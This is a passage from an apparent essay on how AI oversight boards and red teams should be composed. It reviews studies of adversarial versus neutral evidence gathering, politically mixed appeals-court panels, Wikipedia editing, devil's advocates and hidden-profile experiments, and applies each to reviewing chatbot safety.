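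In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's AI again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, the agreement would have been legally binding, covered only released models, and required each company to promise not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them for unknown reasons.

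Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles to rival developers testing each other's models. A tester could use a rival's answers to train a cheaper imitation, and a written warning from a rival could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. The threat of liability would make such a warning hard to ignore, but it also gives developers a reason not to invite one. Ehsan expects that only a rule binding every developer would solve this, and adds that mutual testing by two dominant firms could keep out competitors without making models much safer.

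Elon Musk proposed in July 2026 that leading developers review one another's models before release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The 2025 tests and the abandoned deal covered only models that were already public, but a rival that finds a serious failure before release could still prevent the harm.

### Separating diversity from numbers and time

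Organisers who want a more varied red team often get a larger one as well, which makes it hard to tell how much the variety contributed. Suppose a model has 90 failures. Anyone might look for 50 of them, only religious testers would think of another 20, and only secular testers would think of the last 20. Each tester has a 20% chance of finding any given failure that they might look for. On average, teams working separately would find:

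| Team | Failures found |
|---|---|
| 6 religious testers | 52 |
| 3 religious and 3 secular testers | 56 |
| 12 religious testers | 65 |
| 6 religious and 6 secular testers | 76 |

An organiser who replaced six religious testers with the mixed team of twelve would find 24 more failures, but 13 of those would come from the larger team size alone. Doubling the uniform team also helps more than mixing the team of six. Mixing becomes more valuable as teams grow, because similar people start to find the same failures. Twelve religious testers have found nearly everything they would think of, and adding more of them would not uncover the last 20 failures. Giving the same people more hours would eventually reach the same limit.

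A controlled comparison would hold the number of people, their hours and their pay fixed, and vary only the make-up of the team. It would need many teams of each kind, because one brilliant tester can make a team look good. Half the teams of each kind could choose their own questions, and half could follow instructions like STAR's. If mixed teams did better only when they chose their own questions, good instructions could largely replace diversity.

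To calculate each team's miss rate, the researchers would also need to know how many failures the model has, which nobody knows in ordinary red teaming. One solution is to train a model with, say, 40 deliberate faults and count how many different ones each team finds. The faults should be ones that everyone recognises, such as revealing a fictional patient's address, and the same judges should check every team's reports without knowing who wrote them. A team then couldn't appear better just because its members call more answers harmful, and the reports that the judges reject would show its false alarms. If the researchers planted only faults they thought of themselves, the test would favour people who think like them.

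A cheaper method would be to record each tester's background and what they find working alone, then combine the records into thousands of imaginary teams of equal size. Ganguli and colleagues could not do this because their survey was anonymous. The method works only for testers who search separately, because those who talk to each other may pick up ideas they would not have had alone, or may all follow the most confident person.

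## Do opposed interests bring out more evidence?

Members of a red team can know where to look for failures but have no reason to look hard. Economists argue that a decision-maker will get more evidence by paying a separate advocate to search for each side. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested parts of this theory, mostly on students playing lawyers, judges or advisers. None of these experiments involved an AI system, but several set up a situation similar to a developer presenting its safety tests to a review board.

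### Law students buying facts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only question was whether Adams had acted in self-defence. Each student had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, then chose which ones to pass to a judge. Each fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that any points they kept would raise their pay.

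Half the students were partisans, who worked for one of the two men and earned more if he won. The other half were neutral. They were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. Each student also learned whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral. The researchers decided in advance whether 25, 50 or 75% of the facts a student bought would favour that student's side. For neutral students, who had no side, this was the percentage favouring one of the two men. The table gives the average number of facts each kind of student bought.

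| Facts favouring the student's side | Partisan facing a partisan | Partisan facing a neutral | Neutral facing a partisan | Neutral facing a neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 22.4 | 23.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 19.5 | 22.5 | 23.5 |

Partisans searched reliably harder than neutral students only when most of the facts were against the partisans' side. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral students stopped once they felt sure what had happened, while partisans stopped once they had enough evidence to win, which happened early when their case was strong.

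As a result, two partisans together searched little more than two neutral students. When the facts split 25 to 75, the partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts and her opponent bought 17, for a total of 44.5, compared with 42.5 for two neutral students. When the facts split evenly, the two partisans bought 39.2 and the two neutral students 43.2. Every kind of pair gave the judge about the same number of different facts, 18 to 20. Opposed partisans gave the fewest, but the researchers had only 5 to 10 pairs of each kind, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

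The neutral students acquired about as many facts as the partisans did, even though they gave up points for each one and gained nothing from the verdict. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, someone whose pay does not depend on the result has no reason to search. The students may simply have wanted to do the task properly, a motive that is easier to sustain for an hour in a laboratory than for weeks of reading chatbot conversations.

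Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed this research in 1977, doubted that real lawyers would search harder when a case looked bad. The students had only one case, whereas a busy public defender has many and might settle the bad one to spend the time on a case she can win. A safety group with ten models to examine could likewise drop the model whose failures are hardest to find.

### Bad luck and sound samples

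The partisans had a larger effect on which facts reached the judge than on how many. They passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side. When the facts split 25 to 75, two neutral students gave the judge a record with the same split, but two opposed partisans gave one that split about 36 to 64.

The weaker side's extra searching explains nearly all of this shift. The partisan with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of which helped her. Her opponent bought 17, about 13 of which helped him. If each passes on only the facts that help their own case, the weaker side supplies about 35% of the record.

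Lind and colleagues describe this as protection against sampling error. The first facts found may be unrepresentative, and neutral lawyers pass that error on to the judge. Opposed partisans reduce the error because the one who is losing keeps looking for evidence. But if the first facts do represent the whole case, this extra searching distorts the sample and makes the stronger side's claim look weaker than it is.

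Suppose reviewers are checking a chatbot's answers about self-harm, and three quarters of the first answers they see are good. Two neutral reviewers report that 75% of all its answers are good, while two opposed reviewers report 64%. If the true figure is 50%, the sample was misleading, so the neutral reviewers are 25 points too high and the opposed ones are 14 points too high. If the true figure is 75%, the neutral reviewers are right and the opposed ones are 11 points too low. On these figures, opposed reviewers have the smaller average error only if more than half of such samples are misleading. If doubling an error makes it four times as harmful, opposed reviewers' errors do less harm on average once more than 22% of the samples are misleading.

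How often a sample misleads depends partly on its size. A chatbot that answers well half the time will give exactly three good answers in a quarter of samples of four, but almost never 75 in a sample of 100. Reviewers who can run thousands of tests therefore need little protection against chance errors. They may still have chosen unrepresentative prompts, and running the same prompts again will not reveal that. An opponent who is losing has a reason to try different prompts.

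The experiment probably understates this benefit. The researchers kept the split at 25 to 75 however long a student searched, so a partisan on the losing side could never discover that the first facts were unrepresentative. In a real case that started this way, later facts would tend to be more balanced, and her extra searching would correct more of the error. But the researchers recorded no verdicts, so we don't know whether the judge would have decided better with one record than the other. A judge who knew that partisans tend to turn a 25 to 75 split into 36 to 64 could also correct for that shift.

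Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also reach a mixed result, using a theoretical model. An adversarial court in the model bases its decision on the difference between the most favourable evidence each side can produce, while an inquisitorial court uses the average of a neutral sample. The parties know more than the inquisitor, but the inquisitor is impartial, and neither procedure is better in every case.

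### One partisan facing a neutral reviewer

When a developer presents its own safety tests to an independent reviewer, the developer is a partisan and the reviewer is neutral. Drug approval in the United States works somewhat like this. Kartik and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration relies on evidence from both the company seeking approval and independent investigators.

In Lind and colleagues' experiment, pairing a partisan with a neutral student tilted the record towards the partisan every time. Where 25% of the facts favoured the partisan, 33% of those in the record did. The share rose from 50% to 60% when the facts were evenly split, and from 75% to 88% when most favoured the partisan. The partisan passed on every helpful fact, while the neutral student passed on some facts of each kind, so nobody pressed the other side's case as hard.

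The last of these splits probably comes closest to AI safety testing, because most results are usually good. Unfavourable facts made up 25% of what the lawyers found but only 12% of what the judge saw. The tilt could easily be worse with a real developer, because an outside reviewer may not even know which tests the developer has run, whereas both lawyers in the experiment could buy from the same stock of facts.

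Neutral reviewers may also fail to notice when a partisan's case is one-sided. Neutral students rated a partisan opponent as less fair than a neutral one when the facts were evenly split or ran against the partisan, but not when three quarters of the facts favoured the partisan. Lind and colleagues suggest that the partisan's case then matched what the neutral students already believed, so one-sided advocacy did not seem unfair.

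The developer's staff may not notice it either. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed how likely sexually violent offenders were to reoffend. Their profession requires them to be impartial, but those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to report a higher risk than those who believed they were working for the defence. National Affairs summarises ten other experiments, with 3,104 participants, in which a reward for arguing one side changed what people believed about guilt, character and punishment. This happened even when the researchers paid people to form accurate beliefs, and even among professional lawyers. An organiser who assigns panel members to argue that a reply is safe or unsafe should therefore expect some of them to come to believe their assigned side, and should probably have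 other people judge the reply.

Facing another partisan made the students slightly more candid. Lind and colleagues scored how far each student slanted the facts. A score of 0 meant passing on the same mixture of facts the student had bought, and 1 meant slanting it as far as possible. Partisans scored 0.94 to 0.97 against a neutral opponent and 0.81 to 0.88 against another partisan. Lind and colleagues think strong opposition made students so eager to win that they mistook some harmful facts for helpful ones. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence supported them did tend to pass on more harmful facts.

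Diamond and Zeisel offer another explanation, that a lawyer who expects her opponent to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to mention it first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. A developer that expects a critic to find a failure has the same reason to publish it. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, a critic could make the developer's own reports more complete without finding anything new. However, the experiment's results are consistent with both this explanation and the first one.

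### Judges who already expect guilt

In 1972 Thibaut, Walker and Lind had tested Fuller's argument that judges form a theory of the case too early and that opposed lawyers counteract this. They used much the same tavern fight, with 25 facts suggesting that the stabbing was lawful and 25 suggesting that it was not. Half of the students acting as judges first read about similar cases in which the violence had usually been unlawful. All the judges then heard the facts, either from one person or from a prosecutor and a defender who each read out 25.

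Judges who hadn't read the earlier cases made similar decisions under both arrangements. Those who had read them were more likely to find the defendant guilty when one person presented everything. The difference was greatest halfway through, when some judges had heard only the incriminating facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what a prosecutor says because they expect it to be one-sided, and are less critical of someone who seems balanced. A review board might likewise be less critical of a neutral-looking summary of an AI model's test results.

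In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), Damaska accepted the results but argued that they did not show which procedure is better at finding the truth. In an inquisitorial trial the judge questions the witnesses, but the judges here only listened under both arrangements, so the experiment compared having one person read them the facts with having two. The judges also heard the facts as settled, with nothing to check, so the trial was more like closing arguments than the presentation of evidence.

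His most serious objection was that the researchers had no independent standard for the right verdict, so the judges who followed their expectation of guilt may have been right and those who resisted it wrong. Avoiding false convictions is also a different aim from avoiding all errors. He objected too that the facts were evenly balanced, since almost anything can tip the verdict in such a case. If the evidence had been stronger on one side, the number of presenters might have made no difference.

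The direction of the bias also matters for AI oversight. The researchers made judges expect guilt, so opposed presenters protected them against something like a false alarm. A board that starts from a developer's reassuring report is more likely to miss a failure than to raise a false alarm. Opposed presenters may work just as well against that expectation, but the researchers did not test this.

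Damaska proposed a better experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunken driver killing someone, and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. Other people would watch the film and serve as witnesses. Some judges would question the witnesses themselves, while others would listen as two lawyers examined and cross-examined them. Each judge would write down what happened, and the researchers would compare these accounts with the list. A test of AI panels could use a model with planted faults instead of the film.

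Diamond and Zeisel also thought the inquisitorial arrangements in this research were close to parody. In real European courts, lawyers on both sides suggest evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished, and a strong American judge sometimes asks questions too. Diamond and Zeisel suspected the best arrangement might lie between the two extremes. For an AI panel, this could mean hearing a developer and a critic but letting the chair question both and ask for further tests.

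According to Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, Thibaut and Walker claimed on the basis of their experiments that the adversary procedure was better at both establishing facts and combating bias. They also found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred it. But people can like a procedure for reasons other than accuracy. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, found that members of the public associate adversary procedures mainly with fair treatment and inquisitorial ones with getting the facts right.

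By 1978, as Sevier explains, Thibaut and Walker themselves were recommending inquisitorial procedures for purely scientific questions and adversary ones for legal cases, which they saw as conflicts over who should get what. Sevier rejects this sharp division, since a murder trial can depend entirely on the factual question of who did it. AI reviews contain both kinds of question. How often a chatbot states a lethal dose when someone asks for one is close to a scientific question, but whether it should comfort a grieving user with religion is a conflict between people who want different things. Under Thibaut and Walker's later theory, a neutral investigator would handle the first and opposed representatives would argue the second.

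Scientists and officials in the United States argued over the same choice when they considered setting up a "science court" to keep political bias out of technical questions. At a public hearing held by President Ford's administration in 1976, some critics doubted that anyone could separate scientific facts from moral and political questions, and others feared that cross-examination would add expense and get in the way of finding the facts. The proposal lost momentum after that year's election.

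### Advisers who can say anything

In the law students' experiment, partisans could hide facts but not invent them. Much of what an AI panel hears, such as a member's opinion of how much harm a reply would do, is harder to check. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) studied advisers who are free to lie.

In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it to two advisers, who represented members of a legislative committee. Each adviser then sent a number, true or false, to a third person, who represented the legislature and had not seen the draw. She then chose a number, and earned most if it matched the one drawn. One adviser earned most if her choice was 10 points too high, and the other if it was 10 points too low. In other sessions, the advisers wanted her choice to be 20 points too high or too low. Everyone's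 loss grew with the square of the distance between her choice and the number they wanted.

Even biased advisers were useful. Always choosing 50 would give a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 29 points. With two opposed advisers, the typical error was about 10 points when the gap was 10 and about 18 when it was 20, so the more extreme advisers conveyed clearly less information.

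Adding a second adviser with an opposed bias helped less than the theory had predicted. With a single biased adviser, the typical errors were about 12 and 20 points, which Battaglini and colleagues found were not significantly worse than with two. But they had only four groups in each condition, and the average squared error was 20 to 30% lower with two advisers, so a larger experiment might well have shown a benefit.

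They attribute the disappointing result to what they call the confusion effect. People who heard from one adviser usually followed the advice at least roughly, but people who heard two conflicting numbers sometimes ignored both and chose 50. When the gap was 20 points, they chose a number within half a point of 50 about 11% of the time, although the true number was that close to 50 in only 0.5% of rounds. A board that hears a developer call a behaviour harmless and a critic call it disastrous might similarly ignore both and do what it would have done anyway.

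This is a reason to choose moderate opponents when nobody can check what they say. But the advisers in this experiment learned the true number without having to search for it, so the experiment tested how much they revealed, not how hard they would search. In Che and Kartik's model, people search harder but reveal less when their opinions differ more from the decision-maker's. An organiser who needs members to search for failures might accept somewhat more extreme opponents, especially if the panel can rerun their tests.

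Battaglini and colleagues also tested a rule that limited the legislature to accepting one adviser's proposal or keeping a fixed default of 50. The other adviser could comment but not propose. With a gap of 10 points, the legislature chose almost exactly the proposer's favourite number in about 60% of rounds, and decisions were on average nearly 7 points off in the proposer's direction. When the legislature could choose any number after hearing both advisers, the average tilt was only about 1 point. A board that can only approve or reject a developer's own plan for fixing a failure gives the developer a similar advantage, even if the board hears a critic first.

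*Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports better results for opposed experts. Subjects had 60 seconds to answer each of a series of two-choice school mathematics questions. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each question, two experts who had seen the solution told them which answer to choose. One expert gained when the subjects were right and the other when they were wrong, but the subjects did not know which was which.

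The subjects did better than people who answered alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. This was mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth and subjects trusted answers the two agreed on. Penalties for lying and the threat of verification often made the experts more truthful, and small penalties could work as well as large ones. When the experts could also exchange reasons, they always gave conflicting answers, yet the subjects improved even more. Reasons may therefore help prevent the confusion that Battaglini and colleagues observed, at least on questions where a listener can follow the argument.

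The comparison group had no expert, so the experiment shows that opposed experts can be better than none, but not that they are better than one neutral expert, which is the choice most organisers of AI panels would face. Listeners may also recognise the right answer to a mathematics question once somebody explains it, but members of the public may not be able to do this when two specialists disagree about whether a chatbot's chemistry is dangerous.

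### Who knows about the damaging fact

Michael Block and colleagues reported in 2000 that the better procedure depends on how information is spread between the parties. In their experiment, one of two parties deserved to lose and knew a fact that would discredit its case. In the adversary version, the parties controlled the evidence and a referee only listened before deciding. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation and treated the parties as interested witnesses.

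When only the party in the wrong knew about the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the opponent had a clue about what the fact was, the adversary procedure did better on both measures. A likely explanation is that the referee in the adversary procedure only listens, so the questions have to come from the opponent, who doesn't know what to ask without a clue. With a clue, she knows where to look and has more reason than a referee to keep looking.

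An AI developer that holds most of the evidence usually resembles the first case, at least before it releases a model. Suppose its internal tests show that a chatbot starts to encourage self-harm after about 200 messages. A critic who doesn't know this may try a thousand short conversations, find no problem and appear to confirm that the model is safe. A reviewer with the power to read the test logs and question the staff is more likely to find the problem. A board that only reads the developer's report and listens to its presentation has the benefit of neither an informed opponent nor an investigator.

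After release, the situation becomes more like the second case, because users complain, journalists publish conversations, and anyone can try the model. A critic who has read three complaints about very long conversations knows what to test and what to ask the developer. An organiser could create the same conditions before release by giving critics a list of every test the developer ran, with or without the results. Critics could then ask about missing results or repeat the most worrying tests.

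If the damaging fact stays hidden, the decision-maker has to draw a conclusion from the silence. In Shin's theory, she should rule against the party that was better placed to prove its case. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that people did not reason this way in trials where the fact never came out. Compared with people in the inquisitorial version, those in the adversary version were more inclined to divide the money equally between the parties, and their decisions were less accurate. An AI board that compromised in this way might put a mild warning on a model whose developer had failed to answer a simple question about it. If the organisers want the developer to lose in such cases, they should probably write the burden of proof into the board's rules.

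Boards may also misjudge the evidence they see. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) ran an experiment in which a researcher who had private information and wanted an evaluator's approval chose the sample the evaluator would see. The researchers chose samples much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from it, although they mostly adjusted in the expected direction when conditions changed. A developer choosing which conversations to show may be more predictable than the board interpreting them, so it would be safer to let the board or a critic draw the sample.

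## Do ideologically mixed groups reach better decisions together?

Most of the people described so far judged outputs alone or argued in front of somebody else. A review board has to reach one decision through discussion. A member with an unusual view may correct the others, but they may also talk that member out of a good objection.

The United States courts of appeals offer a long record of politically mixed groups deciding together. Three judges hear each case, and the courts assign them roughly at random, so mixed and uniform panels get similar cases. Researchers usually infer judges' politics from the party of the president who appointed them.

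### One judge from the other party

Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, argued that the third judge's politics matter on a three-judge panel even though the other two can outvote her. If the majority bends the law to get the result it wants, a judge from the other party can act as a whistleblower by threatening to expose this in a written dissent, but only when the law is on her side.

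They tested the idea on the Chevron doctrine, a 1984 Supreme Court rule that told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges who disliked a policy could get around the rule by declaring that the statute was clear and that the agency had misread it. In 1995, for instance, three Republican appointees on the appeals court in Washington struck down a federal requirement to use renewable additives in some petrol. They held that the statute plainly didn't allow the requirement, although the statute let the agency consider environmental effects.

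Nobody can prove that any one of these opinions was insincere, so Cross and Tiller looked for a pattern in the same court's decisions from 1991 to 1995. They generally classed an agency's policy as liberal if an industry group was challenging it, and as conservative if a public interest group or an individual was. The table shows how often the judges accepted the agency's reading.

| Majority's expected view of the policy | Mixed panels | Uniform panels |
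|---|---|---|
| In favour | 37 of 44 (84%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Against | 47 of 76 (62%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |

When the majority had a political reason to reject the agency's reading, mixed panels accepted it nearly twice as often as uniform ones.

Cross and Tiller think this effect probably arises in discussion, when the lone judge from the other party points out a weak step in the reasoning and colleagues who want to follow the law can no longer persuade themselves that they are doing so. Fear of being overruled doesn't explain it well. The Supreme Court was fairly conservative at the time, so Republican appointees who reached a conservative result had little to fear from it, yet they often accepted liberal policies when a Democrat sat with them.

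The evidence is thin, though. If one more of the 21 uniform panels in the bottom row had accepted the agency's reading, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cross and Tiller measured whether panels deferred to the agency, not whether they decided correctly. The doctrine allowed judges to reject a reading that contradicted the statute, so some of the rejections may have been right.

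*Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018), a much larger study, found no whistleblower effect in 1,613 agency interpretations reviewed across all the federal appeals courts between 2003 and 2013. Mixed and uniform panels accepted the interpretations about equally often, even when the panel's politics clashed most with the agency's. At the extremes, uniform panels were slightly more willing to defer, the opposite of what a whistleblower effect would produce.

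The two studies differ in scope and method as well as size. Cross and Tiller looked at one court over five years, and its judges may have behaved unusually. Barnett and colleagues measured each panel's ideology on a scale instead of relying on party alone, and they included cases in which the judges gave the agency less deference than Chevron required. Barnett and colleagues also suggest that judges may have come to follow Chevron more faithfully by 2003. Their estimates suggest that any whistleblower effect was small when the agency's interpretation was conservative. They had fewer than half as many cases with liberal interpretations, so they could have missed a sizeable effect in those cases.

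The Chevron rule may have left a whistleblower little to do. The most conservative panels accepted 66% of agencies' liberal readings when they applied Chevron, but only 18% when they didn't. The most liberal panels accepted 51% of conservative readings with Chevron and 18% without it. Panels chose whether to apply the rule, so some probably invoked it because they already meant to accept the agency's reading. Even so, a clear rule seems to have restrained partisan judges regardless of who sat with them. An AI board with a precise rule, such as one against stating lethal doses, might likewise gain little from mixed politics, but a board deciding whether an answer about immigration is fair has no such rule.

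The Supreme Court abolished the Chevron doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024). Barnett and colleagues had warned that doing so could give partisanship a larger role. If they are right, a lone judge may matter more now than in the years they studied.

### Moderation is not accuracy

Outside the question of deference to agencies, a panel's make-up clearly affects its decisions. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) examined contested subjects such as sex discrimination, affirmative action and environmental regulation. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61% of the time, compared with 50% for panels with one Republican appointee, 39% with two and 34% with three.

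Part of this decline would occur even if judges did not influence one another, because Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. If judges voted at those rates regardless of their colleagues, the four types of panel would reach a liberal result about 51, 45, 38 and 32% of the time, a decline of 19 points. The actual decline was 27 points.

The votes of individual judges are better evidence of influence. On several subjects, Democratic appointees sitting with two Republicans voted conservatively as often as Republican appointees sitting with two Democrats. In abortion and death penalty cases, however, judges' votes did not depend on who sat with them. Strong moral convictions may be harder to change, which matters for a board that rules on such subjects.

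Mixed panels are therefore more moderate, but nobody knows how often the liberal side deserved to win. If it deserved to win 61% of the time, the all-Democratic panels might have been right in every case, and each Republican added would have made the results worse. If the right figure was 45%, mixed panels would have come closest to it. Sunstein and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

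Cohen and Dehejia (2024), in *Judges Judging Judges*, come closer to measuring error. They used more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020 to test whether panels favoured trial judges appointed by their own party, which should make no difference to whether a ruling was correct. Favouritism became significant only after 2000. According to the March 2026 version of the paper, all-Democratic panels after 2000 overturned Republican trial judges about 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic ones in published cases. All-Republican panels overturned Democratic trial judges about 1.3 points more often than Republican ones.

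For mixed panels, the same estimates imply a gap of only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Opposed leanings seem to cancel out, which could happen without any judge persuading another. These gaps are small compared with the overall reversal rate of around 40%. Favouritism was also strongest in ideologically charged cases, so panels may have been reacting to the rulings rather than to the judges who made them.

Recent studies confirm that judges' party matters across many kinds of case. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, linked panels' political make-up to their decisions in kinds of case that account for about 90% of the courts' work. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, examined 32,771 panels from 2017 to 2025. All-Democratic panels reached conservative results about 46% of the time. That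 share was about 7 percentage points higher with one Republican appointee, 16 with two and 22 with three. The gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels has grown from around 5 points in 1970 to around 20.

Labour disputes show a similar pattern. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026) covers 187 cases decided since March 2021 in which employers, unions or workers contested the federal labour board's rulings. The board won 62% of its cases before all-Republican panels, 70% before Republican-majority panels overall and 81% before Democratic-majority panels.

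It isn't clear whether a lone Republican or a lone Democrat has more influence on a panel. ProMarket's *The Pervasive Influence of Political Affiliation on Circuit Court Decisions* (2024) reports that lone Republicans have more. In Sunstein and colleagues' figures, the first Republican on a panel also changed its results more than the first Democrat did, by 11 points compared with 5. In Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler's more recent data, the two effects are about equal.

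Judges may also favour the person who appointed them. *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor*, in the ABA Journal, reports a New York Times count for 2025 in which President Trump's appeals court appointees voted 133 times to let his administration's policies take effect and 12 times against. Other Republican presidents' appointees supported him less often. Yet across all cases, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler found that panels with Trump's appointees were no more conservative than panels with other Republican appointees. The count doesn't show whether his appointees voted out of loyalty or because they agreed with him, but a developer that picks its own board members should expect people to suspect loyalty. Choosing members from both parties would not remove that suspicion if the developer chose them all.

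### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia lets people of any politics edit the same article, and it records every change. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues used these records to compare the groups that edited more than 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science.

The researchers inferred editors' politics from how much text each had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. Scores ranged from close to −1 for someone who wrote only for the liberal articles to close to +1 for someone who wrote only for the conservative ones, and people who had written little stayed near 0. This measure is rough, because an editor who fills conservative articles with criticism counts as a conservative. When the researchers surveyed editors, the scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with the party people said they supported, and only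 28 of the 118 replies were usable for that comparison.

To measure quality, they used a program trained on articles that Wikipedia's editors had graded. It sorts articles into six grades, from "stub" to "featured article". It assigned the right grade 63% of the time and was within one grade 91% of the time. The program bases its grades on features of the text, so a thorough and well-organised article could score highly and still contain false claims.

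Articles whose editors had more varied political scores tended to be better, even after the researchers controlled for length, number of edits, number of editors and the editors' experience. They measured variety as the variance of the scores, which is 0 if everyone has the same score and 1 if half the editors are at each extreme. An increase from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles, about 2 for social issues and slightly less for science, so political variety helped most where politics was relevant to the subject.

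The figure of 19 compares a group in complete agreement with one split between two extremes, but the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of that size would multiply the odds of a higher grade by about 1.12, which would raise an article's chance of getting one from 50% to about 53%.

On the discussion pages, the most ideologically mixed third of groups covered slightly fewer topics than the least mixed third, but used a wider range of words to argue about them. Mixed groups also argued at greater length, with fewer abusive comments, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. They most often cited the rules requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. One editor recalled a fierce dispute over an article related to homosexuality, but thought the article was better for it.

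These editors were volunteers, however, and people willing to argue with opponents in their spare time may be unusually patient or well informed. Good articles might also attract editors from both sides. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that politically mixed groups assembled at random might not do better than uniform ones. The editors also shared a purpose and a rulebook, and administrators could lock a page or ban a troublemaker. A board overseeing AI could copy the rules and the moderators fairly easily, but it would have more trouble finding members as motivated as volunteers who chose the subject themselves.

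### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

An organiser who can't find a real dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the group. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely disagreed with the rest to groups in which one person had agreed to play devil's advocate. Some of the groups with a devil's advocate didn't know what the advocate really thought, some knew that the advocate believed the argument, and some knew that the advocate did not believe it.

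Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three advocates. Even advocates who openly believed what they were saying did less well, so suspicion that they were pretending can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps people dismiss an objection more easily when they know someone asked for it. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

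Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups could choose more information to read before they decided. Those that agreed from the start tended to choose information supporting the option they already preferred. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

These experiments measured how widely people thought and searched, not whether they reached the right answer. They also didn't include the payments that the economists' case for assigned sides depends on, though paying an advocate to win could make the others more suspicious. If a board needs someone to defend religious users' interests, these results favour choosing a believer over an atheist told to argue as a believer would.

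### Facts that only one member knows

Sometimes a group has all the facts it needs, but no member has them all. Suppose three people must choose the safer of two chatbots. All three have read about the same two faults in chatbot B. Each has also found a different fault in chatbot A and told nobody. Each person knows of one fault in A and two in B, so all three prefer A. If they pooled what they knew, they would count three faults in A and two in B, and choose B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

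A group whose members agree from the start may end its discussion before they have pooled what they know. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied this problem by asking 135 three-person groups to choose the best of four job candidates. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, the group rarely found the right one. Groups that began divided did significantly better, even if no member initially preferred the right candidate, and better still if one did. Disagreement made members talk longer and share more of what they knew.

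This experiment does measure accuracy, because the researchers had written the candidates' files so that one was clearly the best. It also suggests that a dissenter can be wrong and still help, which is encouraging for mixed panels. But the members had nothing at stake and no long-held beliefs about the candidates. They disagreed because they had seen different facts, and sharing those facts could settle the disagreement. A believer and an atheist who disagree about how to comfort a grieving user could share everything they know and still disagree.

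In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Sommers showed 29 six-person mock juries a video of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all White, and the others had four White members and two Black members.

| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of discussion | 51 | 38 |
| Facts of the case discussed | 30 | 26 |
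| Factual errors | 4 | 7 |

The mixed juries took a third longer, which may be why they raised more facts. The extra time doesn't explain why they made fewer errors, since people who talk for longer have more chances to make them. White jurors on mixed juries also raised more facts and made fewer errors than White jurors on all-White juries, so the benefit didn't come only from what the Black jurors contributed. The White jurors on mixed juries may have prepared more carefully because they expected disagreement.

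Sommers could measure the accuracy of the jurors' statements by checking them against the video, but he couldn't measure the accuracy of their verdicts because the case had no known right answer. The trial also involved race, and a jury's racial make-up might matter less in a contract dispute. The closest parallel in AI oversight is probably a board reviewing complaints that a chatbot stereotypes people, where anyone can check a claim against the transcripts.

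### How mixed groups fail

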